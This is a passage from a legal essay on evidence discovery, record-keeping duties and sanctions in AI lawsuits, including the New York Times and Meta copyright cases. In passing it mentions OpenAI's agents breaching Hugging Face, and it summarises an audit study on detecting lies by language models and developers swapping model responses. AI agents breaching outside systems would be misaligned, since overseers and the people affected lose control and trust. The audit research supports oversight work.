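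In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software and shut down searches that were still running. By November 14, 2024, the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching. That day, they say, OpenAI engineers erased all their programs and search results from one of the two machines. OpenAI blamed the loss on the way the publishers had used the sandbox. It recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer reliably use the results to tell where the articles had gone.

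The publishers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. They also sent it requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million of them and called the demand unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would run the searches itself, using web addresses and six-word sequences that the publishers supplied.

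Both searches miss some copies. A search for nytimes.com will not find an article that another website republished, or one that has lost its web address. A six-word search misses paraphrases and short quotations. If an article says "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after the audit" and a copy has "quit" instead of "resigned", the two sentences share no run of six words. Stock phrases can also match when nobody copied anything, so an expert still has to check the results.

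### Keeping and producing the ChatGPT logs

The publishers also wanted logs of ChatGPT's responses to users. In November 2024, almost a year after the first suit, they learned that OpenAI had not been preserving these logs for the case. On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying business customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

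OpenAI objected that the order violated its users' privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, along with future logs linked to web domains that the publishers named.

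The parties next disputed which logs the publishers could see. The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and accepted 20 million as a first step. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) then proposed to search the sample itself for potentially relevant logs by matching word sequences, among other methods. That would have left the publishers dependent on searches with the gaps described above. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein affirmed her order in January 2026.

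OpenAI had delivered a first version in December 2025, two months before the end of fact discovery, but with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22. In March she ordered it to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs matter because a sample taken after the filter could make copying look rarer than it had been.

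### Project Giraffe and the state of the case

The publishers now argue that OpenAI could have run many of these searches from the start. They point to Project Giraffe, an internal program they describe as an effort to identify and block infringing outputs (Moreno, 2026, *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*). OpenAI had to name an employee to testify about the program on its behalf and chose Vincent Monaco. Wang (2026) found in an *Opinion & Order* that Monaco had not been sufficiently prepared, and he had to testify again in April 2026.

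According to the News Plaintiffs, that second deposition showed that OpenAI had already searched for their articles and had a set of 78 million conversations without identifying details. They also say that OpenAI let more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample of 20 million be deleted, and replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. OpenAI rejects the accusation and says the motion is built on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, as reported in Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling on the motion seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

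The dispute could affect who wins. In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all because, they say, the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online to answer a question.

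Judge Stein must now decide whether the training was fair use, a defense that permits some copying without a license. In September, both sides asked him to rule without a trial. On November 6, he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

### Kadrey v. Meta

The authors suing Meta had less access to training data than the newspapers did. They never obtained the full composition of the datasets behind Llama or the proportions in which Meta mixed them. Meta had said publicly that it withheld the mixes for competitive reasons. The authors therefore relied on public descriptions of datasets and on prompts designed to make Llama reproduce their books.

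They also had trouble finding out which records existed. A Meta witness testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from LibGen, a library of pirated books. In April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs. Nobody had searched an internal database that recorded approvals for data sources, and the authors learned of it only through a link in another document. In September 2025 a search of another storage system found downloads that Meta had denied. The court allowed more discovery that November.

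By then Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled, in June 2025, that training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. He added that plaintiffs with better evidence of harm to the market for their books would often win. Cen and colleagues suggest that the missing training records contributed to the lack of such evidence. That is possible, but download logs show how Meta got the books, and proof of market harm depends more on sales and on what Llama produces. The late records are more relevant to a separate claim, still pending in March 2026, that Meta distributed pirated books while downloading them.

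### Neutral experts and special masters

Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets judges appoint neutral experts. The expert must agree to serve, and both sides can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases the parties share the cost as the judge directs, and they can still call their own experts. California judges have a similar power, so the judge coordinating the Raines' case could appoint one.

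In the 1990s a federal judge overseeing thousands of suits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, whose findings could inform many of the cases. The panel reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused the systemic diseases at issue. In the chatbot cases, a neutral expert could run agreed tests on a saved model and report the results without giving the families' lawyers a copy of the model. The families would have less control over what the expert looked for, which is a serious drawback if the most revealing questions come up only during the work.

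A special master, appointed under Rule 53, helps the judge run the case. The master might supervise an inspection, decide whether redactions are justified or settle arguments over search terms. Federal judges can appoint one if the parties consent, or for pretrial matters that no available judge can handle effectively and in time. The parties can ask the judge to review the master's decisions. A master with technical training might have prevented some of the trouble in the OpenAI sandbox, since much of it concerned software and lost files. But the judge must consider whether it is fair to make the parties pay for one, and a family suing a large company may not be able to afford half the bill.

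Claimants who rely on their own expert can lose the expert's testimony on procedural grounds. In *Cahoo*, the case about Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the plaintiffs named Christian Sandvig, an expert on algorithmic accountability, as a rebuttal witness. The court barred Sandvig's testimony because it supported the plaintiffs' main case instead of rebutting the other side's experts, and because the plaintiffs had not supplied the full report that the rules require.

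### Trade secrets and user privacy

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Model weights, training data mixes and unpublished test methods can all qualify. Federal courts can still order a party to produce trade secrets in discovery. They usually weigh the claimant's need against the risk of disclosure, and often require production under a protective order. The European Union's new product liability directive likewise lets courts order disclosure while protecting trade secrets.

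A trade secret claim is strongest when a leak would help a competitor. It is weaker for an old test result showing that a retired model gave dangerous advice, because a rival would gain little from it. A court can also let the owner keep a secret but prevent the owner from benefiting from its use. In the Houston teachers' case, the judge reasoned that the proper remedy for dismissals based on a secret algorithm was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. That remedy works when a school district can stop using a score, but it would not help a family seeking damages for harm that has already happened.

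Privacy claims are different because the information belongs to people outside the case. ChatGPT users may have written about their health, work or marriages, and had no chance to object when the publishers asked for the logs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" to protect such conversations. But eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that Judge Wang found the logs relevant and the safeguards sufficient. Removing names does not make a long conversation anonymous, so limits on who can read the logs still matter. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold most evaluation records, because testers usually write the prompts themselves.

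### When lawyers direct the tests

Privilege can block access completely, even for an expert who has agreed to every confidentiality term. One privilege covers legal advice, and a separate work-product rule protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Claimants can obtain factual material that the work-product rule covers if they show a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. A lawyer's own opinions and strategy have much stronger protection.

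Sending a safety test through the legal department does not automatically make it privileged. Many courts ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication. For work-product protection, they often ask whether the company would have produced much the same document without the threat of a lawsuit.

After its 2019 data breach, Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from the security firm Mandiant. A court ordered the bank to produce the report because Mandiant already did such work for the bank and would have written a similar one anyway. The bank had also shared it with dozens of employees and several regulators. After Target's 2013 breach, a court let the company withhold most of the records from an investigation meant to help its lawyers, because Target had run a separate investigation for ordinary business purposes.

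An AI developer could likewise run two sets of tests. Release tests serve a business purpose, so copying a lawyer on emails about them should not make them privileged. The developer would have a much better claim to privilege if, after a complaint, its lawyers designed a separate test, chose the data and kept the results within a small group. The court in *Mobley* left the question open in 2025, but in May 2026 it upheld Workday's privilege claim over the data from its lawyers' bias tests.

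A developer that uses a privileged test to defend itself risks losing the privilege. It generally cannot tell a jury that its lawyers' tests found the model safe and then withhold the rest of those tests. The limits of this rule are uncertain, as a dispute in the OpenAI litigation shows. Before the suits began, OpenAI had deleted two datasets made from pirated books. It first said it had stopped using them, then claimed privilege when the plaintiffs asked for its reasons. Judge Wang ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had waived the privilege. At a hearing the following January, Judge Stein said the lawyer messages might still be protected but that the company's changes of position were "not a good look", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). OpenAI eventually avoided disclosing them, JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic* reports.

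Privilege covers the lawyers' test but not the model. An expert who gets access to a saved version of the model can run a similar test and may find the same flaw. But the new test cannot show that the developer knew about the flaw before the harm occurred, which is often what a claimant most needs to prove.

### What each level of access can establish

With "black-box" access, an expert can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible word. With "white-box" access, the expert can also examine the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

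Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each level helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They then varied how far into the model a probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, which served as their measure of compute. The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, or the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

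$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a=0]\,\right|$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's prediction for a person and *a* marks which group that person belongs to. If a hiring model gives one group an average score of 0.6 and the other 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The other two tasks were detecting a developer that swaps in the model's response to a different input and detecting lies by a language model.

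| Audit task | Models examined | What helped the auditor most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and more compute |
| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | The first hidden layer the auditor could see; queries and compute helped modestly |

Access to more layers did not always help when the auditor faced kinds of lies it had not trained on, but more compute still helped.

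An expert who inspects a model on the developer's own machines has to trust that the answers come from that model, and the study's results for swapped responses suggest that outputs alone are a weak check on this. But the experiments are far from a real lawsuit. Two of the tasks used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, and the probes were trained on examples with known answers, which a claimant's expert would rarely have. A better method might also achieve more with the same access.

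### When one kind of access can replace another

Goyal and colleagues treat two resources as interchangeable when different mixes of them give equally accurate results. In a hiring case, a developer that wants to keep its model's internals secret could offer many more queries and the computing power to use them. The same offer would be much less useful to an expert who suspects the developer is swapping responses.

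Whether a substitute works depends on what the claimant has to prove. Workday suggested that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* use the training data from one of its models to study discrimination. That data could show what the model learned from, but not which applicants received low scores or whether employers rejected them. Source code alone was not enough for the Houston teachers' expert either.

A claimant can sometimes choose a question that takes less access to answer. For hiring cases, *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, by Cen and colleagues, describes a small-model method for showing that a fairer model could exist. The claimant doesn't need to build the fairer model or see the disputed one.

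New testing cannot replace some kinds of evidence. Access to GPT-4o could help the Raines show that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, but no amount of testing or computing power would show what OpenAI knew in May 2024.

### Who learns what the expert found

In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that a protective order could bar a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained only through discovery. Most discovery material never reaches the court's files, but records that the parties do file are easier to open, especially when a judge relies on them to decide the case. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations became subject to release this way.

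Even records filed in court can stay partly secret for a long time, so outsiders can read each side's accusations but often not the evidence for them. The public version of the newspapers' sanctions motion blacks out much of what Monaco said about OpenAI's ability to search its data, and The New York Times (2026), itself a party to the suit, reported that the deposition was largely redacted. The publishers' brief opposing summary judgment, described by PayAuthors (2026), is also public only in redacted form.

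This secrecy has limits. A judge can modify a protective order so that claimants in a related case can use the same records, which could help the states and families now suing OpenAI. Florida law also restricts court orders that would conceal a public hazard. But someone has to know the records exist and ask for them.

A settlement usually ends the inquiry. The Michigan case produced extensive discovery about the fraud system before a $180,000 settlement with four plaintiffs ended it in 2023. The best-known finding about that system, its 93 percent error rate, came from a public review by the state's auditor general, not from the lawsuits. Developers can also restrict investigations they allow voluntarily. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers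 could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

Arbitration can keep a dispute out of court from the start. Many consumer and employment contracts require it, and a private arbitrator then decides the case and how much discovery to allow. Hearings are normally closed and there is no public court file, so other claimants may never learn that an expert found a flaw. Newspapers and authors whose work a developer copied have usually signed no such contract, which may be one reason copyright suits have revealed much more about AI companies' records than customers' suits have.

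## Duties to keep records and penalties for losing or withholding them

An expert can examine only what the developer has kept. AI companies delete logs on a schedule and retire old models, usually for reasons unrelated to any lawsuit. American law generally allows this until a company has reason to expect a suit. From then on, the company must keep the relevant evidence, and a judge can penalize the company for losing or withholding any of it.

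### When the duty begins

The duty to keep records comes from court decisions. Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties but, as federal judge Paul Grimm (2015) noted, does not create the duty. In *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), an appeals court held that the duty begins when a party knows that evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, or should know that it may be relevant to a future one. A company must then suspend routine deletion and instruct staff to keep the relevant material, which is called a "litigation hold".

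California courts, which will hear the Raines' case, start the duty at a similar point. State law protects a company that loses electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), an appeals court held that this protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable and not just possible. OpenAI's duty to keep Adam Raine's logs and the relevant GPT-4o tests therefore began no later than the suit in August 2025, and earlier if the company knew of his death and had reason to expect a claim. The 377 messages its software allegedly flagged are weaker evidence that it had reason to expect one, because a service with hundreds of millions of users flags messages constantly and few lead to a lawsuit.

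The timing also matters for the two datasets of pirated books that OpenAI deleted. According to LegalReader, an OpenAI lawyer said the company deleted them in 2022, and the authors' lawyers suspect that it was trying to destroy evidence. The first authors sued in 2023, so OpenAI had a duty to keep the datasets only if it already had reason to expect such suits in 2022. The News Plaintiffs noted that by July 2026 the authors were planning their own motion over the deletion.

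### What a developer has to keep

A litigation hold covers material relevant to the expected claims. In an AI case, this can include logs, test results, datasets, retired versions of the model, and staff messages about any of these.

Logs are often the first records to disappear. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a 2024 challenge to a visa refusal, the government had used a tool called Chinook to show officers applicants' details in spreadsheets. Cen and colleagues report that the government deleted these spreadsheets daily. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's outputs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. They also say that after The New York Times sued, OpenAI compressed logs at least 24 times, making tens of billions of them unsearchable.

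Staff may also discuss a release decision only in a chat app that deletes messages automatically. In February 2026 OpenAI accused Elon Musk's company xAI of telling employees to use such apps while xAI was planning to sue OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk's xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). No ruling on the accusation seems to have been reported. A company planning to sue has the same duty to keep evidence as one that expects to be sued.

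A detailed test report often can't replace a retired model, although developers may think it can and so overlook these models. Cen and colleagues give two technical reasons. First, a model can respond differently to the same input, and two nearly identical training procedures can produce models that behave differently. Second, a model can do well on the developer's test cases but badly on the kind of person or situation in the lawsuit.

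For example, GPT-4o's 73.5 percent score on long conversations about self-harm is an average over OpenAI's own test prompts, so it doesn't show how the model tended to respond to conversations like Adam's. An expert with the saved model could rerun his messages hundreds of times, count how often the safeguards worked, and check whether a different safeguard would have worked more often. For that test to be fair, the developer would also have to keep the hidden instructions, filters and settings it used with the model.

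### Penalties for withholding records

Rule 37 penalties for withholding records increase if a developer keeps resisting. A developer that loses a motion to compel normally has to pay the other side's expenses for the motion. If it then disobeys the judge's order, it must also pay the expenses this causes, unless it had a good justification.

The judge can also treat disputed facts as established. If UnitedHealth had defied the order to hand over its records on nH Predict, for instance, the judge could have told the jury to accept that the program replaced physicians' decisions. The judge can bar the company from using certain evidence or raising certain defenses, strike out its court papers, hold it in contempt, or enter a default judgment, which means the claimant wins without a trial.

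Some penalties don't require a prior order. A party that fails to disclose information as the rules require can't use it at trial unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless, as Florida Justice's *FRCP 37 Discovery Sanctions* explains. If a company sends an unprepared witness to a deposition, courts can also treat the company as if it had sent nobody.

When a party disobeys a court order to produce records, federal judges in New York choose a penalty by considering why it disobeyed, for how long, whether it had been warned, and whether a milder penalty would work. Russian broadcasters who had sued over pirated television streams took more than two years, and several court orders, to produce the computer file behind a key claim. In 2019 one of these judges barred them from using the file.

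The newspapers suing OpenAI are asking for several of these penalties, though not for a default judgment or contempt. They want the judge to find that ChatGPT's logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. They also want the judge to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, to tell the jury about the finding and to make the company pay their legal fees. OpenAI calls this an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The objection has some force, because how often ChatGPT copies articles is one of the main things the newspapers have to prove. But if OpenAI deleted the logs that would have shown this, the newspapers can't prove it in the ordinary way. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, Bloomberg Law reported.

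A claimant has good reason to seek a preservation order early, as the newspapers did for ChatGPT's logs. Under rulings the newspapers cite, a party that violates a preservation order can face sanctions for negligence alone. Without an order, the most serious penalties for lost electronic evidence require proof of intent.

### Penalties for losing electronic evidence

For Rule 37(e) to apply, a judge must find that a party should have kept electronic evidence for a current or expected lawsuit and lost it because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it. The evidence must also be impossible to restore or replace through further discovery. The rule does not cover physical evidence (Ward and Smith, *Spoiler Alert*), but almost all of an AI developer's records are electronic.

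The two sides may disagree about whether anything has been lost. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the 2024 mishap on its inspection machine destroyed no actual data, because the newspapers could have rerun their searches. If so, Rule 37(e) would not help the newspapers. A developer that has deleted a retired model could also argue that the model's test report adequately replaces it.

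If the evidence is gone and its loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". In *Medcenter Holdings v. WebMD* (2024), a federal court barred a publisher from offering evidence derived from data it had lost from a database. A judge can also let the jury hear how the loss happened.

An adverse inference requires more, because the judge has to find that the party acted with the intent to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the evidence was unfavorable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case by dismissal or default judgment. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), an appeals court held that the claimant has to show only that such intent was more likely than not, although some judges had asked for stronger proof. Direct evidence of intent is rare, but a judge can infer intent when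 bad faith is the only credible explanation for the loss.

No court appears to have imposed an adverse inference on a major AI developer for lost evaluation or training records, so rulings about other technology companies are the best guide. In December 2025, a federal judge in Delaware found that Envestnet, a financial software company, had intentionally destroyed data in a trade secrets case. The jury may presume that the data was unfavorable to Envestnet, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Sanctions Envestnet for Deleted Data in Trade Secrets Suit* (2025). Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Patent and trademark* (2026) reports that a federal judge in a patent case over heart pumps found that evidence had been lost but refused to approve an adverse inference until there was more evidence about why it was lost.

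### How the 2015 amendment changed the standard

Until December 2015, carelessness could justify an adverse inference in some federal courts. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge Financial* (2002), one company failed to produce emails from its backup tapes in time for trial. The trial judge refused to give the jury an adverse inference instruction because the company had not acted in bad faith. The federal appeals court for New York sent the case back and held that ordinary negligence could be enough, on the theory that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence.

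Other appeals courts required bad faith, and companies that operated nationally had to plan for the strictest rule. The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) complained about these differences in its official note, reproduced by the blog e-Discovery Team, and rejected *Residential Funding* by name. It reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably do so because the evidence is bad for them, while careless people may lose helpful and harmful evidence alike.

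This reasoning is sound as a matter of probability. If a developer accidentally loses 5 percent of its red-team logs, and logs that record a serious failure are lost at the same rate as the rest, then a log's absence is no evidence of what it contained. If staff instead delete half of the logs that record serious failures and 5 percent of the others, a log's absence multiplies the odds that it recorded a serious failure by ten.

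*Residential Funding* rested mainly on fairness, though. The court thought the party that controlled the missing evidence should bear the uncertainty created by its loss. The 2015 amendment puts most of that uncertainty on the claimant unless the developer acted intentionally. Judges can't easily avoid the amendment. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that the committee wanted to stop them from using state law or their inherent powers to impose the same penalties. Doug Austin, who writes about electronic discovery, reported in December 2024 that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had rejected inherent authority as a basis for sanctions.

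State courts have their own rules, some of which are more generous to claimants. Greater New York Mutual, an insurer, sued the cybersecurity company SKOUT for failing to detect the warning signs of a ransomware attack. SKOUT had not kept its Slack messages, support tickets and alarm data. In April 2026 a state judge found gross negligence and imposed an adverse inference and legal fees, but declined to strike out SKOUT's defense (Butt, 2026, *Court Imposes Spoliation Sanctions Against Cybersecurity Provider*). This may be the closest comparison to an AI case, because the missing records would have shown what an automated system detected and how the company responded.

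Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes, has its own Rule 37(e). The rule allows an adverse inference for recklessness as well as intent, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026). A federal court in the same state would require intent for that inference.

### A model bill with a fixed record-keeping period

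In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that has no legal force unless a state enacts it. Under the bill, developers would have to keep records for at least six years after releasing an AI model, whether or not they expected a lawsuit.

The developer would have to keep records made at the time that are "sufficient to establish" how it tested the model, protected it from misuse and kept it under human control. The bill lists logs of the model's behavior, results of evaluations and red-teaming before and after release, incident reports, and records of who had authority to override the model or shut it down. If the developer doesn't produce the records for the relevant period, the court "may draw an adverse inference". The bill doesn't state that this failure must be intentional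 or even negligent.

The bill would also treat the most advanced AI models as products under state law and their developers as manufacturers. It lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective, including whether the developer made and kept records of its test methods, its results and any decision to release the model despite known risks. A missing record could therefore hurt the developer in two ways, by supporting an inference against it and by serving as evidence of poor testing practice.

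Other provisions would make it harder for a developer to escape or pass on liability:

- The developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.
- If someone else altered the model, the developer would have to prove that the alteration was substantial and caused the harm.
- Developers, distributors and companies that use a defective model could each be liable for the whole harm if they helped cause it.
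- A developer could not use a contract to make its customers cover its liability under the bill.

The bill does not list saved models or training datasets among the records developers must keep. A claimant could argue that the records are not "sufficient" without the model, but a legislature that wanted developers to keep retired models would do better to require it explicitly.

### An example under both rules

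Suppose a developer finishes red-teaming a chatbot in December and releases it on January 10. The developer's systems automatically delete the red-team logs after 90 days, so the logs are gone by the end of March. A surviving ten-page summary states that testers found no serious failures in long conversations. In June, a user is injured after a long conversation and sues in federal court.

| How the developer lost the logs | Rule 37(e) | Model bill |
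|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion before it had reason to expect a suit | No penalty | Court may draw an adverse inference |
| Careless deletion after it had a duty to keep the logs | Measures to cure the harm to the claimant's case | Court may draw an adverse inference |
| Deletion intended to keep the logs from claimants, after the duty began | Adverse inference, dismissal or default judgment possible | Court may draw an adverse inference; other remedies remain available |

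In the example as stated, the claimant has no remedy under Rule 37(e), no matter how important the logs were. The claimant can still question the testers, ask an outside red-team contractor for copies of the logs, and have an expert test the model if the developer saved it.

The result might change if another user's lawyer had written to the developer in February about a similar injury. The claimant would argue that the letter made further suits foreseeable. The developer would reply that it expected a suit only from the other user. If the judge agreed with the claimant, the judge could sensibly bar the developer from citing the summary as proof that its tests went well. To get an adverse inference, the claimant would need evidence such as a message telling staff to let the logs expire.

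Under the model bill, the duty would begin on January 10. The developer might argue that the ten-page summary counts as its red-teaming "results", so it could delete the raw logs. That argument is weak if nobody can tell from the summary how thorough the tests were. The court could infer that the logs would have shown inadequate testing, but the inference would apply only to whether the model was defective. The claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury.

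Even if a state enacted the bill, federal courts might not apply the inference. A developer would argue that Rule 37(e) already governs lost electronic evidence in federal court and requires intent. The claimant would answer that the bill defines what makes a product defective, a matter of state law, and that the inference depends on a failure to produce records, not on how they were lost. It is hard to say who would win. A legislature could reduce the risk by making the failure to keep records a separate violation with its own penalty.

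### Cost, privacy and innocent loss

Companies have long complained that the threat of sanctions makes them keep far too many records. Gross argues in *A Safe Harbor from Spoliation Sanctions* that this burdens both companies and society. Storage costs vary greatly by type of record, though. Test results and release memos take up little space. A model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. Storing it for six years at 2 cents per gigabyte a month would cost about $3,000. Running it again would cost much more, but the developer would have to do that only if a case called for it.

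User conversations are more expensive to keep, and they raise the privacy objection that OpenAI made to the order to save ChatGPT's outputs. That objection is weak for red-team logs but matters more for the model bill, because "logs of model behavior" could include millions of private conversations kept for six years. The bill has no exception for personal data and does not mention removing names. Legislators could require developers to keep all test records and the complete logs of reported incidents, but only samples of other user conversations.

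The hardest objection is that a developer that loses records through a fire, a failed storage system or an honest mistake could face an inference that its product was defective. The federal rule, by contrast, requires only reasonable steps, and the committee's notes make clear that this does not mean perfection, as JD Supra's *The Rules of Preservation* explains.

Supporters of the bill can reply that the court "may" draw the inference, so it could decline to after a fire. They can add that a developer would know from the day of release what it had to keep, while a company under the federal rule has to guess when a lawsuit becomes likely. A rule that requires intent also gives developers a reason to set short deletion periods, since deleting a log before anyone expects a suit can't lead to sanctions.

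These are good arguments for a fixed record-keeping period, but they don't require the inference to apply to developers who weren't at fault. The bill could let a developer avoid the inference by proving that it took reasonable steps to keep the records. This would protect a developer whose storage failed despite proper backups, but not the developer in the example, which set its systems to delete the logs after 90 days.

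## How burden shifts and liability shields change a developer's choice to disclose

A developer that has kept its records must still decide how hard to fight to keep them private. It can contest a demand for them, settle before the judge rules, or withhold them and accept a legal disadvantage. Developers have more reason to disclose when the law presumes against those that withhold records and limits the liability of those that share them.

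### The developer's calculation

In a simple version of this choice, the developer compares the average cost of disclosing with the average cost of withholding. It discloses when

$$qD + C < rD$$

Here *D* is the damages at stake and *C* is the cost of disclosure, including lawyers' time, redaction and any harm from exposed trade secrets. The developer's chance of losing is *q* if it discloses and *r* if it withholds.

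In a hypothetical example with illustrative numbers, not drawn from real AI cases, two developers each face a $10 million claim, and disclosure would cost each of them $1 million. One has favorable records and would have a 20 percent chance of losing if it disclosed them. The other has unfavorable records and would have a 90 percent chance of losing if it disclosed them. If the claimant can prove little without the records, a developer that withholds them might have only a 10 percent chance of losing. A presumption might raise that chance to 70 percent.

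| Developer's records | Cost of disclosing | Cost of withholding, no presumption | Cost of withholding, with presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable (*q* = 0.2) | $3 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Unfavorable (*q* = 0.9) | $10 million | $1 million | $7 million |

Both developers withhold their records without the presumption, but once it applies, the developer with favorable records discloses because doing so saves it $4 million. The other still withholds, although its expected loss has risen from $1 million to $7 million. The claimant is much more likely to win damages from that developer, but no independent auditor sees the worst records. Even a rule that made withholding an automatic loss might not change this, because the developer would then expect to pay $10 million whether it disclosed or withheld.

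The size of the claim matters too. If the damages are $1 million, the developer with favorable records would pay $1.2 million on average by disclosing and only $0.7 million by withholding, so it withholds despite the presumption. Disclosure pays only when the damages exceed

$$D = \frac{C}{r-q} = \frac{\$1\text{ million}}{0.7-0.2} = \$2\text{ million}$$

A presumption may therefore do little for a rejected job applicant with a modest claim. It works better when courts coordinate cases, since ten $1 million claims that share one production of records would together be well above the threshold.

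### Unraveling

Even without a legal presumption, a court or a customer might also treat a developer's silence as a bad sign. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed how this suspicion could lead every seller to reveal what it knows.

In a simple example, four developers have records that, if disclosed, would give them a 20, 50, 70 and 80 percent chance of losing a lawsuit. If all four stay silent, a court that cannot tell them apart treats each as having the average chance, 55 percent. The first two would do better by disclosing, so they do. The average for the remaining two is now 75 percent, so the 70 percent developer discloses too. Only the worst developer is still silent, and the court can infer from its silence that its records are the most damaging. Economists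 call this "unraveling".

Disclosure costs can stop the process early. In a $10 million case, spending $1 million on disclosure is as bad for the developer as a 10-point increase in its chance of losing. The developer with a 20 percent chance of losing still discloses, which raises the average for the others to 67 percent, so the 50 percent developer discloses too. For the 70 percent developer, disclosing would then be as bad as an 80 percent chance of losing, while silence is only as bad as a 75 percent chance, so it stays silent and the two worst sets of records remain hidden.

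### Penalty defaults

The law can also set a rule that the better-informed side will want to escape. Courts usually fill a gap in a contract with the term most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default" instead, meaning a term the better-informed party dislikes, because that party will then reveal information to replace it.

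*Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, is a famous example. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had not known that a delay would stop the mill. A customer who could suffer unusually high losses therefore has a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

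A presumption against a developer that withholds evidence works in a similar way, since the developer can escape it by opening its records. The European Union's new product liability directive contains one, and the proposed TRAIN Act in the United States would create another for training records. But a developer may have to search years of files, while the mill owner could have protected the business with one sentence. The developer's disclosure also comes after the harm, when the two sides can no longer agree on more care or a different price.

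### Who should carry the burden of proof

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof as a way to save money. In their model, the party with the burden presents the evidence only if it supports that party's case, and the other party presents nothing. A court that wants to keep costs low should give the claimant the burden of proving negligence if

$$P(\text{negligent}) \times c_{\text{claimant}} < P(\text{careful}) \times c_{\text{developer}}$$

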